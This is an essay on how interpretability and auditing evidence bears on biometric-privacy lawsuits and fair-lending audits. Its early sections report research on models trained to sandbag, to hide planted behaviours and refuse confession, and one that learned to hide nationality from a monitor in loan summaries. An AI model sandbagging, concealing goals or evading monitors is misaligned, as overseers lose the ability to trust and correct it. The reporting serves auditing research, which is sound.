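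In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use deception probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also caused false alarms. In the second phase, the auditors could train the models and classified two of the five correctly. A single correct demonstration restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too.

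Three false alarms on three harmless models are consistent with a false-alarm rate as low as about 29%, the lower end of the standard 95% confidence interval. That interval assumes the models are a random sample, but the first group designed them to mislead. Taylor and colleagues say their exercise is too small to give error rates.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which made a larger exercise possible. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from documents describing it. They also trained all the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses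 was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without any access to activations. Tools that used the target's internals had mixed results:

- On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
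- On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.
- Steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

Tools that used the model's internals sometimes helped the agent a great deal. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But with each of two tools that didn't use internals, the agent succeeded in 15.

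This is only indirect evidence about legal disputes. An auditor checking whether a hiring model infers emotion has a specific hypothesis, whereas the agent had to guess what to look for. It often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might use the tools better. *AuditBench* includes no harmless models, so it measures how often auditors miss a behaviour but not how often they wrongly report one.

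### Deception probes and disputed labels

Deception is an obvious target for probes, because a model that lies well may leave no sign of it in its answers. But measuring a probe's error rate requires examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples.

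In many experiments, researchers tell a model to lie or to play a dishonest character, then label the result as deceptive, though the model might only be following instructions in a fiction. If they instead train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may do so automatically, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that an apparent lie is an honest report of a new belief.

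In one of their examples, one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured backgrounds more critically. It may have worked out how to hide the information, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. An expert could show that nationality affected the decisions without knowing which explanation is right, but would need to know to score a detector of deceptive intent.

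*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies a related flaw in some published experiments. Suppose a model gets 50 instructions to lie and 50 to tell the truth, and obeys all of them. A probe that detects only the instruction will look like a perfect lie detector. Telling the two kinds of probe apart requires cases where the model disobeys, and these experiments have none.

The available false-positive rates suggest that many probes respond to such cues. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes on honest text that superficially resembled deception, including sarcasm, recitation and role-play, and found high false-positive rates. They also checked DeceptionBench, a set of test scenarios whose developers had reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, and found that 18% of the prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether the model was deceptive.

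A probe with a high AUC can also perform poorly at the thresholds that matter. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and reported an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The rate of false alarms per run may be much higher than the rate per turn, because a run can have many turns. If a harmless run has 20 turns and the errors are independent, a 2% rate per turn gives a $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, chance of at least one false alarm. Moreover, Google's Gemini produced the runs, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in the text, not inside Gemini.

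Probes may do better when they are matched to a specific type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that matching raised the AUC by 0.108 on average. On one dataset, the AUC rose from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect deception a model never puts into words, and it uses labels that are harder to dismiss. For one test, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts. They gave it a hint that made it switch to another answer, and labelled the new answer deceptive. Nothing in the transcript reveals this label, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising suspicious wording. But the hint may have changed what the model believed, so even this label doesn't establish intent.

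### When the quantity is rare

Suppose an auditor tests 200 models, 20 of which compute a regulated quantity. The test correctly flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 180. That gives 18 correct flags and 18 false ones, so only half of the flagged models compute the quantity, although many people would call the test "90% accurate".

In general, if $b$ is the share of models that compute the quantity, $s$ is the share of those that the test catches, and $f$ is its false-positive rate, then

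$$\Pr(\text{computes it} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

| Models that compute the quantity, out of 200 | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 8% |
| 20 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A negative result is much more reliable when the quantity is rare. If 20 of the models compute it, 164 test negative, and 162 of those results are correct.

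Nobody knows what share of hiring models infer emotion or what share of credit models reconstruct race. The share among companies that get sued may also differ from the share in the whole market, since claimants usually have a reason for choosing a defendant. An expert can still say how much a positive result should change the odds that a model computes the regulated quantity. In this example, it multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1.

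A second test with the same error rates would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, but only if the two tests err independently. The three circuit-finding methods that Yin and colleagues compared did not seem to, since they all failed completely on the same network. A probe and a steering experiment that use the same direction are even less independent, because an error in the direction affects both.

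### From test networks to products

Failures on small networks probably generalize to commercial models better than successes do. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover a circuit from their simple networks won't give faithful results on large language models. A success may not generalize, because each of their networks performs one task, whereas a commercial model performs many with the same activations. But a failure can also come from how the researchers built the network. Training to a perfect score left the *InterpBench* networks with very small gradients, which may be why EAP did so badly on them.

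Planted behaviours have the same problem. Researchers usually add them with brief extra training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of the model. A bias that a lender's model acquired gradually from millions of past decisions could be harder to find. On the other hand, the sandbagging models may have been unusually hard to detect because their makers were trying to fool the auditors. In *AuditBench*, average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the same 14 behaviours into the models. An expert who applied either figure to a commercial product would be guessing which of these training methods most resembled the product's own.

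An expert could get a more relevant false-negative rate from the disputed network itself, by training copies of it to use race in several different ways and asking a colleague to tell them from unchanged copies. The unchanged copies could not give a false-positive rate, because they would also use race if the original does. To measure that rate, the expert would need networks of the same design trained from scratch on artificial applicants whose race is unrelated to their other details. Ruling out a false-positive rate of 10% or more at the usual 5% level would require testing at least 29 such networks with no false alarms, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. Training that many networks is practical for a small credit model but not for a large language model.

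## Court cases on face geometry and voiceprints

Judges have decided the main Illinois biometric cases without error rates and, as far as their rulings show, without any examination of activations. They relied on company emails, a product manager's written statement, experts' readings of source code and, early in a case, only the plaintiff's allegations. At first the legal question was whether software scans the geometry of a face, but later rulings depended on whether the result can identify a person, or on who controls it.

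### A dictionary reading of "geometry"

In the case over Facebook's Tag Suggestions, both sides asked Judge James Donato for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge can give only if the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. Facebook relied partly on a narrow reading of the statute, arguing that a "scan of face geometry" requires an express measurement of facial features, such as the distance between a person's eyes, nose and ears.

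Donato (2018), in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, rejected this reading using dictionary definitions. To "scan" can mean to examine by observation, or systematically in order to obtain data. "Geometry" in everyday use means a configuration, or relative arrangement of parts. Neither word requires measuring distances, depths or angles. Donato added that the legislature clearly meant to regulate new biometric technology "in whatever specific form it takes".

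On this reading, a claimant needs to show only that the software systematically examines a face and obtains data about how its parts are arranged. The claimant doesn't need to find an activation that equals the distance between the pupils. A network that extracts the arrangement in a form a linear probe can read from some layer would fit this description well. But Donato did not say how explicit the data must be, so two experts could accept his definition and still disagree about a network that only encodes the arrangement.

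He also pointed out that Facebook's definition would not have settled the case, because it "merely begs the question of what, in fact, happens" when the technology runs. He therefore denied both sides' motions and left the facts to a jury.

The plaintiffs also had internal emails, which a jury might have found easier to follow. In them, Facebook employees seemed to understand that the company was collecting what is "normally referred to as biometric data". The emails show how employees classified the product, which could help determine whether a violation was negligent or reckless. They are poor evidence of what the network computed, because the employees, like the experts, could not tell that from the code.

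Courthouse News' *$30B Facebook Privacy Suit Headed for Jury Trial* put the class at up to 6 million people and the possible damages at $6 billion to $30 billion. The case later settled for $650 million, about 11% of the lower figure.

### Landmarks and the learned embedding

The plaintiffs' expert, Atif Hashmi, and Facebook's expert, Matthew Turk, disagreed less than it seemed, because their strongest points concerned different steps. Hashmi's best evidence came from the alignment step, in which the software turns the face to the front. Turk argued mainly about the network that processes the aligned picture.

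An inspector can examine the alignment step without interpretability research, by printing the coordinates of the six points it starts from. Facebook's DeepFace paper called the system's success "highly dependent" on this step. Donato read "geometry" as the relative arrangement of parts, and a list of where someone's eyes, nose and mouth are is a very clear record of that arrangement.

Turk's replies were weaker than they may have sounded, even for the learned network. He said that the network analysed all the pixels and no particular facial feature, but a program that measures the distance between the eyes also has to start from all the pixels. He also said that the network would produce a face signature (Facebook's name for the embedding) from a picture of something other than a face. This shows that the network has no built-in check for a face, but not what it calculates when it receives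 one.

Hashmi also concluded from the source code that the learned network's representation step progressively extracts complex features such as the eyes, nose, chin and mouth. But what a layer extracts depends on the weights, so to support this he would have needed to run the trained network and test its activations.

A probe for facial landmarks would be the obvious start, but its score is easy to misread. The software aligns faces by centring and scaling them, so everyone's eyes end up in nearly the same place. A probe could therefore be nearly right by always guessing the average position, without using the activations. The expert would have to report how much the probe improves on that guess and compare the result with untrained copies of the network. An interchange intervention could then test whether the embedding depends on the arrangement of the landmarks.

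### What research on face embeddings could have added

Research published since the settlement bears on Facebook's claim that its network used "unknown criteria". *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy et al., 2025) found that the embeddings of networks trained only to tell people apart were still organised partly by recognisable attributes, such as hair colour, and by image properties, such as contrast.

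This evidence would have helped the plaintiffs answer the suggestion that the numbers are unrelated to features a person would notice. It would not have proved that Facebook scanned face geometry, because hair colour is not an arrangement of parts. The effect of contrast might even have helped Facebook, since contrast is a property of the photograph, not the face.

Strehle and Tong (2025) studied how sensitive face recognition networks are to the shape of a face, which is closer to what the statute covers. If changing only the shape moves the embedding, the embedding depends on shape, which is hard to reconcile with Facebook's position that its technology had "no express dependency" on facial features. Turk could have answered that any change of shape also changes pixels. A useful control would be to change the lighting or skin texture by the same amount, measured in pixel brightness, while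 keeping the shape fixed. If the embedding moved much further when the shape changed, pixel differences alone would not explain the larger movement. Even then, the experiment would show only that shape affects the output, not that the network represents shape at some intermediate step.

A third approach, which researchers were using by 2024, is to train a second network to draw a face from its embedding. A good likeness shows that the embedding retains a lot about the face. But the second network was trained on many faces and can fill in missing details with typical ones. Suppose the distance between the pupils ranges from 58 to 68 mm in the test group. A network that always drew the pupils 63 mm apart would never be wrong by more than 5 mm, so a maximum error of 5 mm would be no evidence that the embedding contains the distance. The expert should check whether people with wider-set eyes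 also have wider-set eyes in their drawings.

Reconstruction also shows only that geometry is encoded, and a photograph encodes geometry too. An experiment on face shape would therefore have been more useful than an accurate reconstruction for the question Donato left to the jury. In either case, findings about other networks would only have been a reason to run the same tests on Facebook's network.

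### Whether a face signature can identify anyone

Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, brought the next case over Tag Suggestions. His friends had uploaded photographs of him, and the software had made face signatures from them. In *Zellmer v. Facebook, Inc*, Donato (2022) rejected his claim about consent because Facebook could not realistically get permission from every stranger in its users' photographs. Zellmer also claimed that Facebook had no public policy for deleting biometric data. On that claim, Donato thought the dispute over what face signatures were would need a trial.

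On appeal, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed with him on both points. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Nelson (2024) held that the Act protects people whether or not they use a company's service. But Meta, formerly Facebook, still won. Nelson reasoned that an "identifier" must identify, so the Act doesn't cover a scan of face geometry that can't identify anyone. He then found no genuine dispute that Zellmer's face signatures could not identify him.

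Meta's main evidence was a declaration by Gary McCoy, a product manager. McCoy stated that the numbers in a face signature do not correspond to features such as the eyes or nose, or to the distances between them, and that nobody can reverse-engineer the numbers. The software compared each signature with stored templates, which existed only for Facebook users. It checked only users who had turned on face recognition and were connected to the person who uploaded the photograph. It then deleted the signature.

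Zellmer relied on the facts that face signatures could predict age and gender, that the software set a "recognizable indicator" for his face, and that it recorded the coordinates of the face within the photograph. Nelson replied that gender only halves the number of possible people, and that the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman. The indicator meant only that a picture contained a usable face, and coordinates that give the size of a face don't identify the person.

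The evidence about age and gender is essentially a probe result, and it conflicts with part of Meta's account. Nelson accepted that no one can reverse-engineer a face signature "to derive information about a person", but he did not dispute that signatures can predict gender, which is information about a person. Reconstructing faces from Facebook's signatures would also have contradicted McCoy's statement that reverse-engineering was impossible, but Zellmer seems to have offered no such experiment. That experiment might have created a factual dispute, although Meta could still have argued that a drawing of a stranger doesn't reveal the stranger's name and that the signatures existed for only a fraction of a second.

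Whether a signature could identify someone depended more on the database than on the network. The network made the same kind of signature for users and non-users, but the software could find a match and suggest a name only for users. An expert who compared the activations for a user's face and a stranger's face would probably find the same computation. Under *Zellmer*, however, the legal result can differ because only the user has a stored template.

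The law professor Eric Goldman criticised the decision for blurring the difference between data that identify someone and data that "can be used to identify" someone. His *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* gives the example of combining a stranger's face signature with the photograph's caption. He also notes that computer scientists can often identify people from several pieces of data, none of which would be enough alone.

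A simple calculation supports his argument. In a population of 12 million spread evenly over 80 years of age, knowing someone's gender and exact age leaves 75,000 possible people. Seventeen more yes-or-no facts, each halving the remaining group, would single out one person. A face embedding that encodes many attributes could therefore identify someone even though no single attribute does, if somebody has a database to compare them with. An expert who tests only for age and gender will understate what an embedding can reveal.

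### A hash of the whole picture

Four days before the *Zellmer* ruling, a federal judge in Illinois interpreted the word "identifier" similarly. Mark Martell had uploaded a photograph of himself to X, which checked it with Microsoft's PhotoDNA. This program turns a picture into a digital signature called a hash and compares it with the hashes of other pictures to find copies. Martell argued that hashing a picture that contains a face necessarily scans the face's geometry.

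Judge Sunil Harjani dismissed the complaint in *Martell v. X Corp* because a program could make a unique hash of a whole photograph without treating the face differently from the background, and Martell had alleged no facts to suggest otherwise. He also held that a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying someone, asking how a company could otherwise notify the person and obtain consent.

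This is the difference between encoding a face and extracting its geometry, although Harjani did not use those terms. A hash might change whenever a face in the picture changes, but change just as much when someone edits a tree behind the face. An expert with access to PhotoDNA could measure how much the hash changes after edits of equal size to faces and to backgrounds. If the hash were no more sensitive to faces, Martell's theory would be hard to sustain, and no one would need to study the program's internal steps.

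Martell's case did not reach that point. At this early stage, a judge takes a plaintiff's factual allegations as true but can disregard bare conclusions. Harjani contrasted Martell's complaint with one against Google, which alleged that the software located a face and made a template of its "unique contours". He also mentioned a case against McDonald's, in which the complaint alleged that an AI voice assistant extracted pitch, volume and duration and that the company used the data to identify individual customers.

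A plaintiff therefore has to describe the computation plausibly before getting the evidence that would show whether the description is right. Published research on similar systems could help here, even though it would be weak proof at trial. If most face recognition networks of a certain type are sensitive to face shape, it is at least plausible that the defendant's network is too.

### Rulings that left the computation undecided

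The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, has recently dealt with several cases about face data without having to decide what the software computed. *Svoboda v. Amazon* (Scudder, 2025) upheld a class action over a feature that let customers virtually try on lipstick and eyewear. *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC* (Easterbrook, July 2026) revived a similar case against a company that sells glasses for computer users.

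Gunnar did not deny that the Act covers information about faces. It relied on an exclusion for information collected for health care treatment, saying that its glasses relieve eye strain. Judge Frank Easterbrook thought the try-on feature seemed "aesthetic, not medical", even if the glasses served a health purpose. He left the question open for evidence and sent the case back to the lower court.

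Gunnar's concession avoided the difficult question of whether data that capture a face's geometry can also identify the person. Software that draws glasses on a face has to find the eyes and nose, but it does not have to identify the customer. It may therefore obtain geometry in *Donato*'s sense without producing anything that could identify the customer in *Zellmer*'s sense. A face signature, by contrast, can be used to recognise a user but may not contain geometry in any explicit form. If courts require both, a claimant has to show that the same data meet both conditions. For a try-on feature, an expert could test whether the landmark positions from one visit are distinctive enough to identify the same customer on another visit. For a face signature, the expert would have to look for geometry in the activations.

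In August 2026, the same appeals court rejected a claim over Samsung's Gallery app, which groups photographs of the same person. The plaintiffs alleged that the app measures the length, width, depth, spacing and location of facial landmarks and turns these measurements into a face template. Lee's opinion in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (2026) assumed, without deciding, that the Act covers such templates. The plaintiffs lost because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung controlled the data, which stayed on customers' phones.

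Judge John Lee compared the app to a camera lucida, a device with a prism that helps people trace what they see. Someone who draws portraits with it collects information about faces, but the manufacturer doesn't. The plaintiffs pointed out that customers could back up their photographs to Samsung's servers. Lee replied that this did not imply that the face data was backed up too.

Lee acknowledged that companies know far more about their systems than customers do, but he expected plaintiffs to find enough in patents and other public documents to make their claims plausible. Outsiders can often examine a model on a customer's phone more easily than one on a company's server. Under the ruling, however, proof that the phone computes face geometry won't make the company liable if the company never receives the data. Lee declined to follow a 2021 decision that had let a similar claim against Apple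 proceed. In that case, users alleged that they couldn't delete the face data or turn the feature off, and that only Apple could access the data.

### What a company could do with a voice recording

*Zellmer* helped Meta in a case about faces but has so far hurt it in a case about voices. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user who had dictated messages, sent recordings and made calls through Messenger, alleged that Meta had collected her voiceprint. Meta wanted to disclose only the technology it had "set up" to analyse the voices of Illinois users of Facebook and Messenger.

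In January 2025, in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Susan Illston of the Northern District of California ordered Meta to disclose what its technology could do with voice recordings, as well as what Meta had actually done with them. In explaining the order, she stressed that the *Zellmer* court had reached its conclusion only after both sides had exchanged evidence and the judges had studied how face signatures worked.

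Meta later argued that it had never created the "output representations" that would capture what is unique about a user's voice, and that any such representation would be "functionally anonymous", according to MLex's *Meta files reply in support of judgment against US case over voiceprints* (2026). Server logs and source code could help test the first argument by showing whether Meta ran a program that makes voice embeddings. Testing the second would require making some embeddings and trying to match them to people.

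In June 2026, Illston refused to end the case. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, an account of the ruling by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, quotes her view that it did not matter whether Meta had identified Delgado by her voice, because the Act "applies if it could". Delgado had evidence of systems that linked recordings to accounts and matched users by probability. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint could exist only if a user had first enrolled by submitting a voice sample under their name.

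This standard makes it harder for a company to defend itself with evidence about what a network computes. If an expert proved that no system at Meta ever calculated an embedding of Delgado's voice, Delgado could still reply, under Illston's approach, that Meta had the recordings, the software and the account data, and could have combined them. MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) describes Meta's objection that a recording should not become a voiceprint just because a company can convert it into something else.

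Meta has a point, because any clear recording encodes the speaker's voice and speaker recognition software is widely available. If the ability to run such software were enough, almost every company that stores calls would hold voiceprints. Illston declined to "precisely delineate" when voice data become a voiceprint and found only that Delgado had enough evidence for a trial. MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that in July she refused to allow an immediate appeal because *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard.

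An expert could test this kind of capability directly by taking recordings from 1,000 users, removing the names, and using Meta's existing systems to match each recording to an account. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The expert should run the test twice, once with the account data attached to the recordings and once with only the sound. If the match rate fell to 0.1% without the account data, the systems would be identifying people by their account data, not their voices. Neither ruling gives a match rate at which data count as identifying.

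### Meeting assistants that separate speakers

Several recent lawsuits concern software that transcribes online meetings and labels who said what. A common way to separate speakers is to cut the recording into short pieces, calculate a voice embedding for each piece, and group pieces with similar embeddings. The software can then label the groups "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" without access to anyone's name.

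In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, the plaintiff attended a virtual meeting of an Illinois nonprofit organisation that had turned on the Fireflies assistant. She alleges that she never opened an account with Fireflies or agreed to its terms, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* quotes the company's website, which advertises a function that "identifies different speakers in meetings and audio files". "Identifies" could mean that the software recognises a particular person or only that it tells one voice from another.

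Microsoft draws a similar distinction in a case over its Teams software, arguing that "routine transcription functions" do not create voiceprints because they are not personally identifying (Adlin, *Microsoft Says Teams Info Not 'Voiceprint' Under BIPA*, 2026). In August 2026, a California judge let an Illinois biometric claim against Otter.ai proceed along with wiretapping claims, but considered only whether the allegations were plausible (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). A suit over Zoom's AI Companion followed (Richards, *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent*, 2026).

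Products can produce identical transcripts in very different ways. For example, a meeting service that receives each participant's audio separately can label speakers without analysing their voices. Two simple tests would distinguish three plausible designs. In the first, two people take turns speaking into the same microphone. In the second, someone who gave their name in one meeting joins a later meeting from a new guest account under a false name.

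| How the software labels speakers | Separates two people at one microphone | Recognises the voice at the later meeting |
|---|---|---|
| By each participant's own sound channel | No | No |
| By grouping voice embeddings within a meeting | Yes | No |
| By comparing voices with stored, named embeddings | Yes | Yes |

The design that groups embeddings within one meeting is the hardest to classify. It calculates something distinctive about each voice, but if it deletes the embeddings afterwards, it resembles Facebook's treatment of strangers' faces. The company could argue, following *Zellmer*, that the embeddings cannot identify anyone. A plaintiff could answer, as Delgado did, that the company also has names, email addresses and calendar invitations.

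If the software fails to recognise the guest in these tests, that does not show that the company deleted the guest's voice embeddings, because the software might store them without using them for recognition. The plaintiff would need to inspect the company's databases to find out. The software might also separate two people at one microphone by what they say, for example if one mentions being the other's manager. The testers should therefore read the same neutral text. If the software still separates them, it is almost certainly using the sound of their voices.

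### What a model's weights contain

Two copyright judgments from November 2025 dealt with a related question, whether a model's weights contain the works it learned from. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German organisation that represents songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The Munich Regional Court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, because short, simple prompts were enough to produce them and the lyrics were too long and distinctive for the match to be a coincidence. The court concluded that the weights contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though nobody could identify which weights held them.

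A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because training it had involved copying Getty's photographs, though it did not contend that the finished model stored copies of them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that a model that does not store or reproduce the works cannot be an infringing copy. She described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned during training.

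The two first-instance judgments conflict less about the facts than they seem to. The Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, and the parties in the London case did not dispute whether the photographs were stored. Neither judgment shows what language models or image generators contain in general.

The German evidence is also stronger than a typical probe result. The model itself produced the lyrics from a prompt too short to supply them, so no separate decoder could have learned the answer on its own. A face recognition network can't be tested this way, because it returns an embedding and can't be prompted for the distance between someone's eyes. An expert who wants that distance has to train a decoder, whose estimate may only reflect what faces usually look like.

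## Audits by monitors, regulators and AI developers

Auditors often get the company's data and sometimes a working copy of its model, which the plaintiffs in the biometric cases lacked. Even so, two prominent audits of American consumer lending compared only inputs and outcomes, without examining the steps between them. AI developers do examine the steps between input and output in their own language models, but often to find out whether a model deceives people or recognises that it is being tested.

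### Upstart's inputs

Upstart runs a US lending platform whose machine-learning model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early. The model uses applicants' education as well as ordinary credit data. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded that Upstart charged graduates of some minority-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of the firm's four public reports.

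The monitor, Relman Colfax, first had to decide whether any input was a "close proxy" for race. Courts and agencies have not clearly defined the term. Relman Colfax took it to mean a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. That definition has two parts, so the monitor planned a test for each.

The monitor first tested whether Upstart's inputs predict race. It estimated race from surnames and addresses, then measured predictions with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect model. Guessing at random in proportion to each group's size scored 0.434. A linear model with all the inputs scored 0.495, and a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can combine inputs, scored 0.480. The monitor judged both gains too small to matter in practice. It also ranked the inputs by how much each revealed about race. All scored below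 0.1, and the monitor had set the threshold for concern at 0.3.

In the second test, the monitor would have retrained Upstart's model separately on white and non-white applicants, with and without the suspect inputs. Within either group, an input can't improve predictions by distinguishing white applicants from non-white ones. If it stopped being useful in both groups, its value in the full model probably came from its correlation with race. The monitor never ran this test because no input had failed the first one.

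The monitor's test of individual inputs did not show what the model computes from them. Suppose that neither renting a home nor having a car loan reveals anything about an applicant's race on its own, but most applicants with exactly one of the two are Black. Each input would pass the test, but a model could combine them into an internal variable that tracks race. Relman Colfax called such combinations "interaction variables" and acknowledged that its method could not show whether any of them acted as proxies. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) repeated this caveat when it announced the findings.

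The random forest's low score is some evidence against such hidden proxies. The audited model calculates every internal variable from the inputs, so none can contain more information about race than all the inputs together. But the random forest scored lower than the linear model, even though it can represent more complicated patterns, so it probably missed some of the available information. It may also have missed combinations of inputs that predict race. Errors in the estimated race labels would also have lowered the scores.

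A more direct test would search the model's intermediate results for proxy use. Datta and colleagues did this with a decision tree, but a commercial model might have too many intermediate results to search.

The second part of the definition made a difference for age. Some inputs were good predictors of whether a borrower was 62 or older, as expected for a variable such as the length of a credit history. The monitor did not call them proxies because it found no evidence that their usefulness came solely or largely from age. Upstart still adopted a formal policy of capping some time-related variables, so that all credit histories longer than the cap are treated the same.

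### Where the monitor and Upstart disagreed

The monitor found no close proxies, but it did find that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a noticeably lower rate. It treated a gap as practically significant if a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's. (The lender in the earlier example, which approves 42% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, has a ratio of 70%.) The monitor then found a potential alternative model with a smaller gap, but the monitor and Upstart could not agree on how accurate an alternative had to be.

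Suppose the current model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, give or take 1, and the alternative scores 79.5. The monitor, Relman Colfax, would accept the alternative because 79.5 is within the current model's range of uncertainty. Upstart wanted to compare the models directly. If the alternative scored 0.5 lower on the same applicants, give or take 0.1, Upstart would count it as worse. Relman Colfax replied that a difference can be statistically clear and still too small to matter to the business, but conceded that a court might side with Upstart. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without an agreement.

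The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule makes this dispute less important under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the search for an alternative model is part of disparate impact analysis. In the rule's official commentary, the Bureau also limits proxies to neutral criteria "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. An input that failed both of the monitor's tests would therefore not count as a proxy without evidence of intent.

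The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule. The plaintiffs include BLDS, a firm that worked on the Upstart monitorship. They filed the case in Washington, D.C. on 27 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

### Apple Card and the choice of controls

New York's investigation of Apple Card began with a complaint on Twitter in November 2019. A technology entrepreneur reported that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, made the lending decisions. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes three kinds of evidence:

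- The department looked for policies that treated women differently and found none.
- It ran a regression, a statistical comparison that adjusts for other variables, on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants.
- It asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. The bank pointed to factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments.

The department concluded that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no unlawful discrimination. It did not publish the regression's results or list the variables it had adjusted for, and the choice of variables can change the result. Suppose men get an average limit of $10,000 and women $8,000, but the gap disappears among people with equally long credit histories. A regression that adjusts for credit history will show no difference between men and women, even if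 the bank's model gives credit history too much weight and so underestimates how reliably women repay.

Relman Colfax left out such adjustments when it measured Upstart's approval gaps, because they can hide the effect of an automated model and the possibility of a fairer one. The same lending data could therefore pass New York's review and still lead Upstart's monitor to look for an alternative model. Whether to adjust is partly a legal choice about which differences between applicants count as legitimate, and looking inside the model would not settle it.

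The bank's explanations are weaker evidence. They show that lawful factors could account for each decision, but a model can also use those factors to calculate something that correlates with sex. Outsiders could not rule that out without knowing how the bank produced the explanations.

Other lenders face similar choices with little official guidance. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed people who do this work. Many described reviewing inputs one at a time, and some institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. One interviewee complained that regulators still offered "no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance".

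### A test for revealing inputs

An Upstart employee has since proposed a more systematic test. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, measures an input's *proxy capacity*, or how strongly its most revealing values indicate membership of a protected group. Let $X$ be the input, and let $Z = 1$ for members of the group. The test divides the values of $X$ into regions $R$, such as individual colleges or income bands, and flags the input if

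$$\max_R \Pr(Z = 1 \mid X \in R) \ge T$$

The threshold $T$ depends on the group's share of all applicants, $\pi$. If a group makes up 80% of applicants, a college where 90% of applicants belong to it reveals little. If the group makes up 3%, a college where 40% belong to it is a strong clue. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence, $B$, which is how many times more common the revealing values are among members of the group than among everyone else. Bayes' rule then gives

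$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

The table compares this with a fixed rule that flags an input only if some region is at least 95% one group.

| Group's share of applicants | Threshold $T$ when $B = 19$ | $B$ needed to reach a fixed 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 614 |
| 20% | 83% | 76 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 80% | 99% | 4.75 |

A fixed threshold would give the smallest groups the least protection. Sharma's test also detects signs of group membership that averages miss. In one simulation, a group's members were concentrated in a narrow range of an input's values. The input's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, but the group made up 91% of the most revealing region. Upstart's monitor relied on measures that summarise a whole population, so it could have overlooked such an input.

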